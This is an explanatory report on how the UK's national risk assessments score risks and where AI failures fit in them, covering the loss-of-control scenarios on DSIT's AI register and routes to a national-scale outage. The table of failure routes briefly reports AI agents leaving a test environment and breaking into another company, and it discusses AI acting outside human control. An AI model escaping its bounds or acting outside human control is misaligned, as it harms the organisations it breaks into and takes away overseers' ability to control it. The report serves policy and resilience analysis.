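# AI-enabled catastrophic and systemic failures in national risk assessments

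## What is a national risk assessment, and how does it rate a risk?

In a national risk assessment, a government compares the most serious risks to the whole country, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks, power failures and wars abroad. It scores each risk on the same two scales, one for how likely it is and one for how much harm it would do. The resulting list is called a risk register. Many countries publish one, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for business disruption.

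Governments use such a list mainly to decide what to prepare for. They can't write a separate plan or buy a separate stockpile for every imaginable disaster, and the scales let officials compare a heatwave with a cyber attack. The scales also show where different disasters would do similar damage. A storm, a saboteur and a software fault can all cut the power, and a hospital needs a generator in each case. The all-hazards approach means assessing and preparing for accidents, natural hazards and attacks within one system. Common-consequence planning means preparing for the effects that many risks share. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the British government says it does both, and that it keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for any kind of emergency.

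### The classified assessment and the public register

The United Kingdom publishes its method as well as its results, so an outsider can follow a risk through most of the process. Central government and local planners work from the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The National Risk Register is the public version, written for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. Households get their advice from a separate government website. The latest edition of the register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 95 risks, up from 89 a year earlier. Of the 95, 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios.

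The public version omits some detail about sensitive risks. For the most sensitive, officials group several scenarios and plot a single point at the average of their scores, according to *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The 2025 edition plots one point for conventional attacks on infrastructure, which include attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and civil nuclear sites. The worst of those could well score higher than the average. Some highly sensitive areas do not appear individually.

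England also has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. Each forum writes a risk register for its own area. Single agencies also assess narrower sets of risks. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), covers a selection of health threats over the next five years in more detail than the national register does.

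### The owner and the scenario

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department, which is responsible for the scores. The Department of Health and Social Care owns the pandemic risk. The energy department leads on a national power outage. It would work with the company that runs the electricity system to restore power, while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals or schools. The UK government kept this lead-department model in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, arguing that departments have the expertise and the relationships with their sectors. It also gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role.

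The UK government scores a risk only if it first meets certain criteria, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has published from an older edition of the classified assessment. The scenario had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security. It also had to be credible within two years, which generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable, could replace that threshold. The harm had to be considerable, and the scenario had to represent a type of risk, because the government tries to avoid including several entries with similar consequences.

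Risks that failed the tests for inclusion went onto a list "under review". A risk could fail because a more likely risk would have similar effects, or because there was not enough evidence to assess it. A department that wanted to add a new risk had to make its case to a cross-government steering group, which asked whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry captured, and whether it was much more likely than similar entries. The 2026 guide does not repeat these tests, so the details may have changed.

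Once a risk is included in the assessment, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. This common standard allows risks to be compared, which would not be useful if one department described its mildest flood and another its worst cyber attack. In the older classified pages, the scenario was meant to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on intelligence, data or historical precedent.

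Deciding which extremes to set aside takes considerable judgement, and the choice affects planning. Until 2023 the pandemic scenario described an influenza-like illness, and planners assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. After Covid-19 the government rewrote the scenario around an unspecified pathogen with no assumed route of transmission.

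### Scoring likelihood

The likelihood score is the percentage chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once within a set period. That period is five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and severe weather, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The 2026 bands are:

| Score | Chance within the period |
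|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The scale is logarithmic, with each band boundary five times the one before, so a risk that scores 3 is about five times as likely as one that scores 2.

The owner of a non-malicious risk estimates its likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. Attacks require a different method because terrorists do not strike as regularly as rivers flood. Assessors consider the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert their judgement into a percentage on the same scale used for non-malicious risks.

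Because the periods differ, a natural hazard and an attack can share a column on the chart even though the attack is more than twice as likely in any given year. If the chance is the same every year, a score of 4 means roughly 1% to 5.6% a year for a natural hazard and 2.5% to 13% for an attack.

The verbal labels can also mislead. The 2026 guide labels the 5–25% band "High". The same band is "highly unlikely" on the intelligence profession's verbal yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Both labels make sense because nearly everything in the assessment is improbable, and "High" means likely compared with other rare events.

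### Scoring impact

Owners assess harm along seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which takes in deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
- essential services, from transport, water and energy to banking and schools
- the economy
- behaviour, meaning public outrage and changes in what people do
- security, including the strain on police, armed forces, borders and courts
- international order
- the environment

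The scores concern mainly harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Each dimension gets 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. For three of the measures behind those scores, the UK government printed the thresholds in its 2025 register:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
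| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original. The 2026 edition seems to keep the same figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" rating in the new register means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

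Assessors then combine the seven scores into one, using a method that has changed over time. In the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies*, overall impact was the average of five dimension scores. Averaging lowers the overall score of a risk that severely damages one part of national life and spares the rest. The 2026 guide describes a different principle, in which the most severe consequences drive the result.

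The UK government's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), a chapter of the classified assessment that the Covid-19 Inquiry has also published, shows how this works in practice. Most dimensions have several indicators, each worth up to five points, and the maximum across all indicators is 145. An outbreak of a new infectious disease that the authorities contain gets only 17 of the 45 points available for essential services, yet its score for that dimension is 5. This is consistent with scoring each dimension by its worst indicator, though the chapter gives no formula.

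### Expert challenge and the matrix

Panels drawn from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and government then review the work. They look for gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainty and help to settle inconsistencies between the impact scores of different risks. The guide gives avoiding groupthink as a reason for mixing them. For the assessment that the government completed in 2022, some panels covered a theme, such as cyber, and others covered a type of harm across all risks, such as damage to essential services. Another looked only at the effects on vulnerable people. Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that might change it. The page for an individual risk shows this rating as lines extending from the plotted point, but the summary chart, which most people will look at, leaves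 them out.

That chart, the risk matrix, plots likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. In the older classified edition, a risk's position guided how it was planned for. Risks in the red zone would probably need specific plans, while those of limited or moderate impact could rely on generic preparation for common consequences. Severe but much less likely risks were a matter for judgement.

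### A pandemic on the matrix

The pandemic, number 56 in the 2026 register, illustrates the whole method. In the classified chapter, half the population falls ill, 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. Half of a population of about 67 million is 33.5 million people, which gives 1.34 million hospital patients and about 840,000 deaths. Both figures match the public scenario.

These numbers describe an unmitigated pandemic, in which neither changes in people's behaviour nor government measures slow the disease. They are therefore the burden to plan for rather than a forecast. The likelihood score is also for a pandemic of this severity, and would be higher for a milder one and lower for a worse one.

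In the 2026 guide, the UK government puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years, a score of 4, and its impact at 5. In the classified chapter, the pandemic scores 103 of 145 points for harm, including all 10 for behaviour, 30 of 35 for human welfare and 35 of 45 for essential services, but none for the environment. On the 2026 matrix it sits in the top row, one column from the right. The only other risk in that cell is the loss of drinking water through a failure of water infrastructure. A national power outage is in the same row but further left, because the government thinks it is much less likely.

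The highest impact score, 5, has no upper limit, so events that differ greatly in severity can receive it. The contained outbreak in the same chapter involves up to 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal, so it causes at most 500 deaths. Its final impact score is 4. The pandemic causes 840,000 deaths and scores 5. The thresholds for deaths rise fivefold at each step up to 1,000, and the top score covers everything above that. If the thresholds had kept rising fivefold, 840,000 deaths would have scored 9.

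### Acute and chronic risks

All of this applies to acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-running pressures that erode security, the economy or way of life. The government classes climate change, antibiotic resistance and the evolving impact of AI as chronic risks.

The UK used to include both acute and chronic risks in a single classified assessment. A department with a chronic problem such as modern slavery had to write its scenario as an increase or decrease over a set period. The government dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022, and later explained that the usual scoring of probability and impact is less effective for them because they are systemic and enduring. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* now covers 26 such risks under seven themes.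 It uses futures and systems thinking, and does not plot any of the risks on the matrix.

A chronic risk can make an acute one more likely or more harmful, so the division between them is less clear in practice. A warming climate brings more floods, for example, and if antibiotics stop working, more people die of secondary bacterial infections during a pandemic. At every update, the owners of acute risks must therefore show how chronic risks appear in their scenarios, interact with them and make them worse.

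### Catastrophic, systemic and existential

People often use "catastrophic" and "systemic" interchangeably, but only "catastrophic" has a fixed place on the UK scale, where it means an impact score of 5. The term refers to the size of the harm, and a thousand deaths is enough to reach the threshold on that measure.

A systemic failure takes down several essential services at once, usually because they depend on one another or on something they share. An explosion that killed 1,100 people on one industrial site would pass the catastrophic threshold for deaths, but it would not be systemic if water, power and banking carried on as normal. A national digital outage would be systemic almost by definition, since it would hit communications, transport, border control and finance together, but it would not necessarily be catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 register rates the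 impact of such an outage anywhere from moderate to catastrophic.

"Existential" refers to something much larger, the end of humanity or a collapse from which it could never recover. A national register's matrix has no separate row for this, so an existential event would score 5, the same as a long nationwide power cut. AI could therefore cause a catastrophe in the register's sense without being able to end civilisation. Several thousand casualties or tens of billions of pounds in losses would reach the top band on those measures.

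### What the method takes for granted

The method needs an event that can be described, with a beginning, a course and effects to enter in the spreadsheet. It scores each event separately and only notes which others might coincide with it. Each risk also needs an owner, in practice a department whose existing duties cover the problem. The time window has to suit the risk. Two or five years is long enough for floods and terrorist plots, whose general character changes little before the next review. Finally, there must be some basis for a probability, whether past frequency, a model or intelligence about an attacker, because a risk with too little evidence could end up on the "under review" list with no score.

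An AI failure is hard to describe in advance because it could take unprecedented forms. It is also hard to assign to one owner, because it could spread from one company's system into sectors overseen by different departments. The time window is a problem too, since the technology can change a great deal within two years. The probability is hard to estimate because no AI failure on a national scale has happened yet, so there is no past frequency to base it on.

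## Where does AI appear in national risk assessments today?

In the United Kingdom, AI appears in three places, although an AI failure is not plotted separately on the national risk matrix. The government's Chronic Risks Analysis describes AI as a chronic risk but does not score it. The owners of acute risks, such as cyber attacks, must allow for AI when they update their scenarios. The science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control, where AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is hard or impossible.

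### A chronic risk since 2023

The UK government first named AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 National Risk Register, but it left all chronic risks off that edition's matrix. The Cabinet Office explained that emergency planners would find the register easier to use without them, and that long-term problems needed a separate process, which the government was still setting up. For two years, AI was listed as a chronic risk with no published analysis from that process.

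The analysis came out in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, chose the 26 risks by consulting officials and outside experts. For each risk, they reviewed the literature, drew on existing scenarios or ran workshops on how it might develop, and mapped the chronic and acute risks most likely to interact with it. Each entry covers current evidence, vulnerabilities, examples of what is being done and possible futures, and includes a diagram of links to other risks. None of the entries has a score, so the analysis doesn't show whether AI is a bigger danger than, for example, antibiotic resistance.

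### What the AI entry covers

The four-page AI entry mainly concerns frontier AI, which the UK government defines as highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Much of the entry is about people misusing AI that works as intended. Criminals can use it for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse. Hostile actors can use it for disinformation and cyber attacks, and people who previously lacked the skill for such attacks may now be able to carry them out. The government expects easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, to help less sophisticated attackers in the short term.

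Another large part is about how society adjusts. Businesses may automate office work, with finance and insurance especially exposed, and lower employment would reduce income tax revenue. Unequal access to AI could widen global inequality, and the technology uses more and more energy. The two big long-term uncertainties the government sees are how many jobs AI will destroy and create, and whether countries competing for economic and military advantage will enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree on controlling misuse.

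The AI itself goes wrong in only two of the entry's examples. A model can produce biased or harmful output because of biases in its training data, and an attacker can insert harmful data to skew its output, which is known as data poisoning. The entry does not mention loss of control, and the closest it comes is a remark in the definition that rapid progress may outpace safety measures. It also gives no example of an AI system failing while it helps to run a power grid, a bank or a hospital.

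The diagram of links has the same emphasis. It connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including disinformation and organised crime. The two acute risks both involve a human attacker. They are a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, since frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon. Officials call these links examples, so they may have considered others, but the diagram gives no starting point for planning for accidents.

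The evidence was also ageing when the government published it. Most of the sources cited in the entry date from 2023 or earlier, and its examples of AI's abilities are generating content, passing exams and making images from text. The age of the evidence matters more for AI than for most of the other 25 risks because the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, according to the entry. At that rate, it would grow between 64-fold and 256-fold in two years, the period over which the government scores malicious risks. The next Chronic Risks Analysis is due before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029.

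### Digital dependence in the other entries

The Chronic Risks Analysis does discuss accidents and breakdowns elsewhere, in entries about digital technology in general. In the entry on digital platforms, the government warns that power grids and traffic systems rely so heavily on these platforms that a disruption could cause "catastrophic failures". It links that reliance to the acute risk of a technological failure at an institution that financial markets depend on. It also notes that digital services increasingly use AI.

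A separate entry covers the dominance of a few global technology companies. Two of them controlled 70–90% of the UK cloud computing market in 2023, so a fault or an attack at either could affect many customers. The government also says these companies have more money to develop AI models, which concentrates AI risk too.

An AI-enabled systemic failure would be the loss of several essential services at once, where AI caused the failure, carried it out or made it much worse. The material for such a scenario is spread over three entries, which cover AI, the services that depend on digital systems, and the small number of suppliers behind them. The government links the three entries but doesn't describe an event that combines them.

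The government's guidance leaves readers to work out how chronic risks might combine. Officials suggest that an organisation pick several, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. The organisation then chooses the most challenging scenario, considers how it would develop over periods from one year to more than twenty, and decides what to change. The government's example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. In it, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, and companies try to hire more cyber security staff but cannot find enough skilled people.

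This is a sensible exercise for a single company or council, but the results can't be combined into a national picture because each group invents its own event. Two hospitals could both report that they had tested themselves against AI risk when they had tested completely different things.

### The new digital entries of July 2026

The 2026 register kept AI as a chronic risk and added several related acute risks. The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, on which the UK now relies less. These changes raised the total from 89 risks to 95.

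Five of the new entries concern digital systems. Three are cyber attacks, on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office says it added these three amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. The fourth is national disruption to data infrastructure. The fifth, "digital resilience failure", draws on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

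Infosecurity Magazine has summarised the scenarios for four of the five. In the attack on data infrastructure, a sophisticated attacker hits one or more colocation data centres (buildings where many organisations rent space for their computers) and takes customer information, intellectual property or operational details. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years.

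In the water scenario, destructive malware infects the systems that control a water company's equipment. The company can no longer monitor or control its plant, a large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. In the police scenario, the attack compromises investigations and prosecutions, puts officers at risk and cuts off access to important intelligence. The worst effects last several days.

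A digital resilience failure would be much broader. Communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting would shut down, and smartphones and other smart devices would fail on a large scale.

The scores come from Infosecurity Magazine for the three attacks and from the matrix in the government's 2026 guide for the two failures:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
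|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | 5–25% over two years | 3, moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | 5–25% over two years | 3, moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | 5–25% over two years | 3, moderate |
| National disruption to data infrastructure | 5–25% over five years | 4, significant |
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% over five years | 4, significant |
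| AI (chronic) | no score | no score |

Infosecurity Magazine gives a much wider range for the last of the failures, with a likelihood of 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The two accounts are consistent if the wider range is the confidence rating. The central score would then be 4 on both scales, with one band of uncertainty in each direction. The government's best guess would be a significant event, but it wouldn't rule out a catastrophic one.

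The magazine also introduces some of the new scenarios as possible causes of mass casualties, but a scenario can be rated moderate without causing them. The most severe type of harm drives the overall score, so an attack on police systems could be rated moderate for its effect on security, even if it caused few or no deaths.

On these scores, the government expects more harm from the two broad failures than from any of the three attacks. The attacks are more likely in a given year, because the government scores their likelihood over a shorter period. On the matrix, a digital resilience failure is in the same cell as severe space weather, as low temperatures and heavy snow, and as an outbreak of a new infectious disease.

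None of Infosecurity Magazine's four summaries specifies AI as the attacker's tool or as the cause of the outage. AI seems to have influenced which risks the government added more than how it described them. If an AI system brought down the same services, the effects would be much the same, and planners could reuse most of their preparations for a digital resilience failure. The likelihood score would be less useful, because the government based that risk on the lessons of a software fault, and an AI system that acts in unexpected ways could fail more or less often than ordinary software.

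The government also knows less about the country's ability to cope than the scores might suggest. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a website that collects parliamentary records, the responsible department said it had made no overall assessment of the UK's resilience to a loss of digital services. It relies instead on the classified assessment of each risk's likelihood and impact.

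### AI inside the scores of other risks

AI can also affect the matrix through its existing entries. The UK government names AI among the chronic risks that risk owners must consider at each update. It gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to attempt them. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, made a similar point about criminals, while also speaking of AI's "huge opportunities".

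According to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, has warned that AI is making a wide range of threats much worse, including cyber attacks and efforts to build biological weapons.

The public register doesn't show how much difference any of this has made. The government publishes one likelihood score for each risk and doesn't say what share of it comes from AI. The scores also cover wide bands of probability. If AI quadrupled the chance of a serious cyber attack from 6% to 24%, the score would stay at 4, but a further rise to 26% would move it to 5. A steady increase in likelihood could therefore leave the score unchanged for several editions and then appear as a sudden jump.

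AI is even harder to find in local planning. The 2026 guide lists example priorities for all of England's local resilience forums, and none of them mentions AI. The technology-related priorities include cybersecurity for local services in Gloucestershire, digital resilience in Nottinghamshire, the resilience of satellite navigation in Cumbria, and increasing reliance on technology in Thames Valley. The list is only illustrative, and a forum that prepares for a cyber attack may well consider AI. Still, local planners use the national assessment as their guide, and it includes no AI event for them to prepare for.

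### The science department's AI risk register

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a minister in the department, replied on 25 February without saying whether it would. He said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers it (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

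He then pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK". It spans national security, defence, the economy and society, and already includes loss-of-control scenarios. The next edition of the national register followed less than five months later, but the government did not name loss of control among the new risks in its guide or press release.

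So the government has chosen to record loss of control over AI as a risk to the country, but outside the list it uses to compare national emergencies.

The AI register dates from 2023 and is maintained by the Central AI Risk Function, a DSIT team set up that autumn. Bhatti (2024), then a minister in the department, explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the team assesses AI risks centrally, monitors those on the register and finds an owner for each across government. DSIT itself handles measures that apply to many AI risks at once, but in many cases another department takes the lead.

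This arrangement helps with finding an owner for an AI risk, because a team that looks at AI as a whole can notice a danger that falls between departments and assign it to one of them. When asked how DSIT decides what goes on the list, Bhatti said the team would look across the whole AI ecosystem, including at factors that affect many risks at once. When asked whether a department faces a deadline for acting once a risk is on the register, Bhatti said the right plan depends on the nature of the risk.

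Departments also need to agree on what loss of control means before they can share responsibility for it. In February 2026, an MP asked DSIT how it defines the term and whether other departments use the same definition. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the DSIT minister Narayan (2026) replied that AI models could pose new risks by behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways. He added that many experts take seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control, and that the government's AI Security Institute was researching the subject.

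### Comparing AI with other risks

A separate register makes it hard for ministers to weigh loss of control against floods, pandemics or power cuts when they decide what to fund. Risks in the national assessment all go through the same scoring and expert challenge. Jarvis gave no score for the loss-of-control scenarios and didn't say whether DSIT uses the same scales. If DSIT has rated one of them "high", that may not mean the 5–25% chance over five years that it would on the national matrix.

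The lists may also reach different people. Local resilience forums plan from the classified national assessment. Jarvis described the AI register as a DSIT document and did not mention local planners using it. If those planners don't see the register, hospitals and councils won't have considered what they would need to do in a loss-of-control event, though their generators and paper records might be useful.

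There are reasonable arguments for keeping a specialist list of AI risks. It can include risks of every size, from biased hiring software to a national emergency, whereas the national register includes only the most serious. Specialists can revise it when a new model appears, without waiting for the next national update. They can also list a risk when there is too little evidence to estimate its probability. Under the older national rules, such a risk might have been left "under review".

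The government could accept all of these arguments and still include loss of control in the national register. UKHSA, for example, has its own assessment of health threats, but a pandemic still appears on the national matrix. A specialist register can supply the evidence for a national entry in the same way.

The public register leaves out some highly sensitive areas, so the classified version could contain an AI scenario that outsiders can't see. Jarvis did not hint at one when asked directly about the national register. He referred to the chronic risk and to DSIT's list.

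### What the public can check

Public scrutiny of the AI register has mostly come through written questions from members of Parliament. In February 2024 one MP asked DSIT to publish the list of risks, and Bhatti confirmed that the department had set up an initial register. In a follow-up question, an MP asked how many risks the department had identified and how many it had put on the register. DSIT gave no number, but said it had committed to publishing the register and would begin in spring 2024.

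That September, after a change of government, an MP asked whether DSIT planned to introduce an AI risk register. Clark (2024) replied that the register had existed since 2023. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new government still intended to introduce the register its predecessor had announced, and Vallance (2024) again described the work of the Central AI Risk Function. Parliamentarians, whose job includes checking on the government, evidently found it hard to establish that the register existed, let alone whether its contents were right.

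Outsiders can challenge an entry in the national register because its assumptions are published. A hydrologist, for example, can use them to argue that the flood scenario is too mild. Critics of the loss-of-control scenarios cannot do the same with the ministerial answer of February 2026, which does not include what happens in the scenarios, how likely DSIT thinks they are or how much harm it expects.

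In an April 2026 letter, four MPs asked the government for a national debate on the country's digital dependence (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026). They also wanted Parliament and the public to see the analysis behind the government's management of four chronic technology risks: AI, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies, and end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. The first three have entries in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Encryption is listed there without an entry because the government's analysis of it is still under review.

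In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee told the government to stop being "squeamish" about describing threats to the public. It thought people would respond to honesty with trust instead of alarm. The committee wanted openness about threats in general, but its criticism was mainly about hostile states. It also found dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans across the country, most of them unconnected to the others.

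## How could AI cause a failure on a national scale?

To score an AI failure, a government first needs a scenario that leads from an initial fault to the loss of essential services. Four routes are plausible. An AI model or supplier that many operators depend on may fail. Attackers may use AI against infrastructure. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) may go beyond their instructions. AI may expose a weakness in a technology that everyone uses, such as encryption.

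Some of the links in these routes have happened, either with AI or with ordinary software, and the rest are inference:

| Route | Links that have happened | Links that are inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dependence | One supplier's faulty update disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines on the same day, without AI | A faulty AI model does the same, and staff can't take over |
| AI-assisted attack | AI models found and used unknown flaws in real companies' systems during a test | Attackers do this to many utilities at once, and services stop |
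| Agents exceeding instructions | Agents left a test environment and broke into another company | Agents with access to infrastructure damage it or shut it down |
| Shared weakness | AI models found flaws in cryptography that protects the internet | Attackers use the same flaws before operators can replace it |

### When many operators depend on one supplier

The clearest precedent for shared dependence is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent Windows machines an update meant to gather data on new attack techniques. The company's checks had missed a defect in the update, which crashed machines that were online during the next 78 minutes (CrowdStrike, 2024). Mac and Linux computers kept working.

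The CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024). The damage was so widespread because of who owned those devices. Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* lists airlines, police departments, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres among the organisations disrupted. Among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, the outage affected every airline and about three quarters of the top health care companies and banks. CrowdStrike had only about 15% of its market the year before, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). A supplier can therefore disrupt several essential services at once without dominating its market.

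Parametrix (2024), an insurance company that monitors cloud services, estimated that the outage directly cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health care companies lost about $1.9 billion of that and banks about $1.1 billion. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the loss. It made the estimate five days after the outage. The estimate covered only large American companies, so the worldwide cost was presumably higher.

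Recovery took much longer than the fault itself. Many customers had machines running again within hours. CBS News reported that more than 97% of the Windows machines with CrowdStrike's software were back online by the evening of 24 July. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Recovery was close to complete by that point, since the number of connected machines normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

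An AI model could cause a similar outage if its supplier released a faulty version to every customer at once. The fault might also be harder to notice than a computer crash, because a model that starts to give wrong answers could keep running for hours, and each operator might blame its own data or staff.

AI services have already failed because of a supplier they shared with other businesses. On 18 November 2025, an automatically generated file crashed systems at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites. ChatGPT became inaccessible, along with government, hospital and bank websites, according to *Mass Criticality*, Aybars Tuncdogan's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Less than three weeks later, a second fault affected about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic. A hospital that bought AI models from two competing companies, so that one could replace the other,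 might still lose both if the two companies relied on Cloudflare.

Using a variety of systems helps when they differ in the part that fails. Tuncdogan notes that Linux systems kept running during the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, while an earlier problem with the same software had affected some Linux servers but not Windows. An organisation that used both operating systems would have kept some of its computers running each time.

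### How much infrastructure depends on AI

A faulty AI model can take down a power grid only if the grid's operators rely on the model for something they can't quickly do another way. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the United States is moving toward this kind of reliance, as AI becomes essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The paper compares this shift with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks that they still struggle with.

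The consequences of an AI failure depend on where the model is used. A failure at a bank may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failure in a utility's AI-enabled control system could cut off power or water.

Pendleton and colleagues identify two further ways a fault could become a long outage. First, AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so a power cut could disable an AI system that engineers were using to restore power. Second, they expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in during a failure.

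These are reasons to expect more dependence, but they don't establish that any grid would lose power today if a particular model failed. That would require knowing which operators use the same model, for which tasks, and how long they could manage without it. Kolasky, who co-wrote the paper, says in *From Code to Concrete* that recent technology outages have shown how poorly people understand the possible consequences of a failure in digital infrastructure.

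### How a local fault spreads

The later part of the chain, from a failed computer system to lost services, is better documented. *When digital systems fail* (2026) is a joint report by the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the Paris university Sciences Po. Its expert group wrote scenarios for a solar storm, a heatwave and a break in undersea cables. All three triggers are physical, and the experts call the timings illustrative.

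The heatwave scenario is the most useful to anyone planning for an AI failure, because no single fault looks serious at first. On the first two days, data centres struggle to stay cool and electricity use reaches 97% of the grid's capacity. Power cuts of 8 to 12 minutes follow. Each problem is too small to trigger an emergency, so nobody coordinates a response. On the third day, some data centres suspend less important services, and mobile networks slow down.

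On the fourth and fifth days, backup power falters at one data centre during a 14-minute power cut, and the centre takes 31 hours to recover. Meanwhile, the health authority loses its system for finding free beds and directing ambulances. Three hospitals coordinate by telephone, and emergency response times in the area rise by 34%. Retailers can't settle payments for 19 hours, and many shops close. By the sixth day, mobile connectivity in the city centre has dropped to 12% of normal for four hours, and the civil protection authority can't send its alert to every phone.

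A faulty AI model could cause the hospital system or the payment system in this chain to fail. Many organisations may not have considered what would happen if a supplier's AI model failed, just as the health authority in the scenario has never considered what would happen if its data centre overheated.

Real events support parts of the scenario. According to ITU, a fire at a single data centre site in Strasbourg disrupted about 3.6 million websites in 2021. In 2025, a sudden power loss in Spain disrupted telecommunications across Spain and Portugal. ITU also cites research in which up to 89% of the digital disruption from natural hazards came from knock-on effects rather than direct damage. That research covered storms and floods, so the percentage may not apply to software or AI.

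Human fallback is the weakest safeguard in all three scenarios. Business continuity plans assume that staff can return to manual procedures, but hospital workers who have only ever used electronic records can't find patient information without them. ITU's experts compare this with aviation, where pilots now get special training to fly without satellite navigation. A utility that hands control-room work to AI would need similar training for its staff.

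### When attackers use AI

An attacker could cause the same loss of services on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyber attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had given a similar timescale in a joint statement in June. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the timescale as "not years, it is months".

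Both are forecasts, and several of the companies sell AI or security services, which gives them a commercial interest in the response. Still, there is direct evidence that AI can carry out the first part of such an attack. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its models had broken into real systems by previously unknown routes, without seeing the source code.

Breaking into a company's systems doesn't by itself stop its service. Even the successful attack in the UK register's water scenario affects only one company's customers. A national failure would require attacks on many companies at once, or on a supplier they share.

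AI could help attackers target many organizations at once, because hundreds of agents can work at the same time, while a criminal group may have only a few skilled people. Attackers have already harmed many organizations by attacking a supplier they share. Tuncdogan describes a ransomware attack on Marquis, a software supplier, that was reported in December 2025 and affected more than 70 American banks and credit unions.

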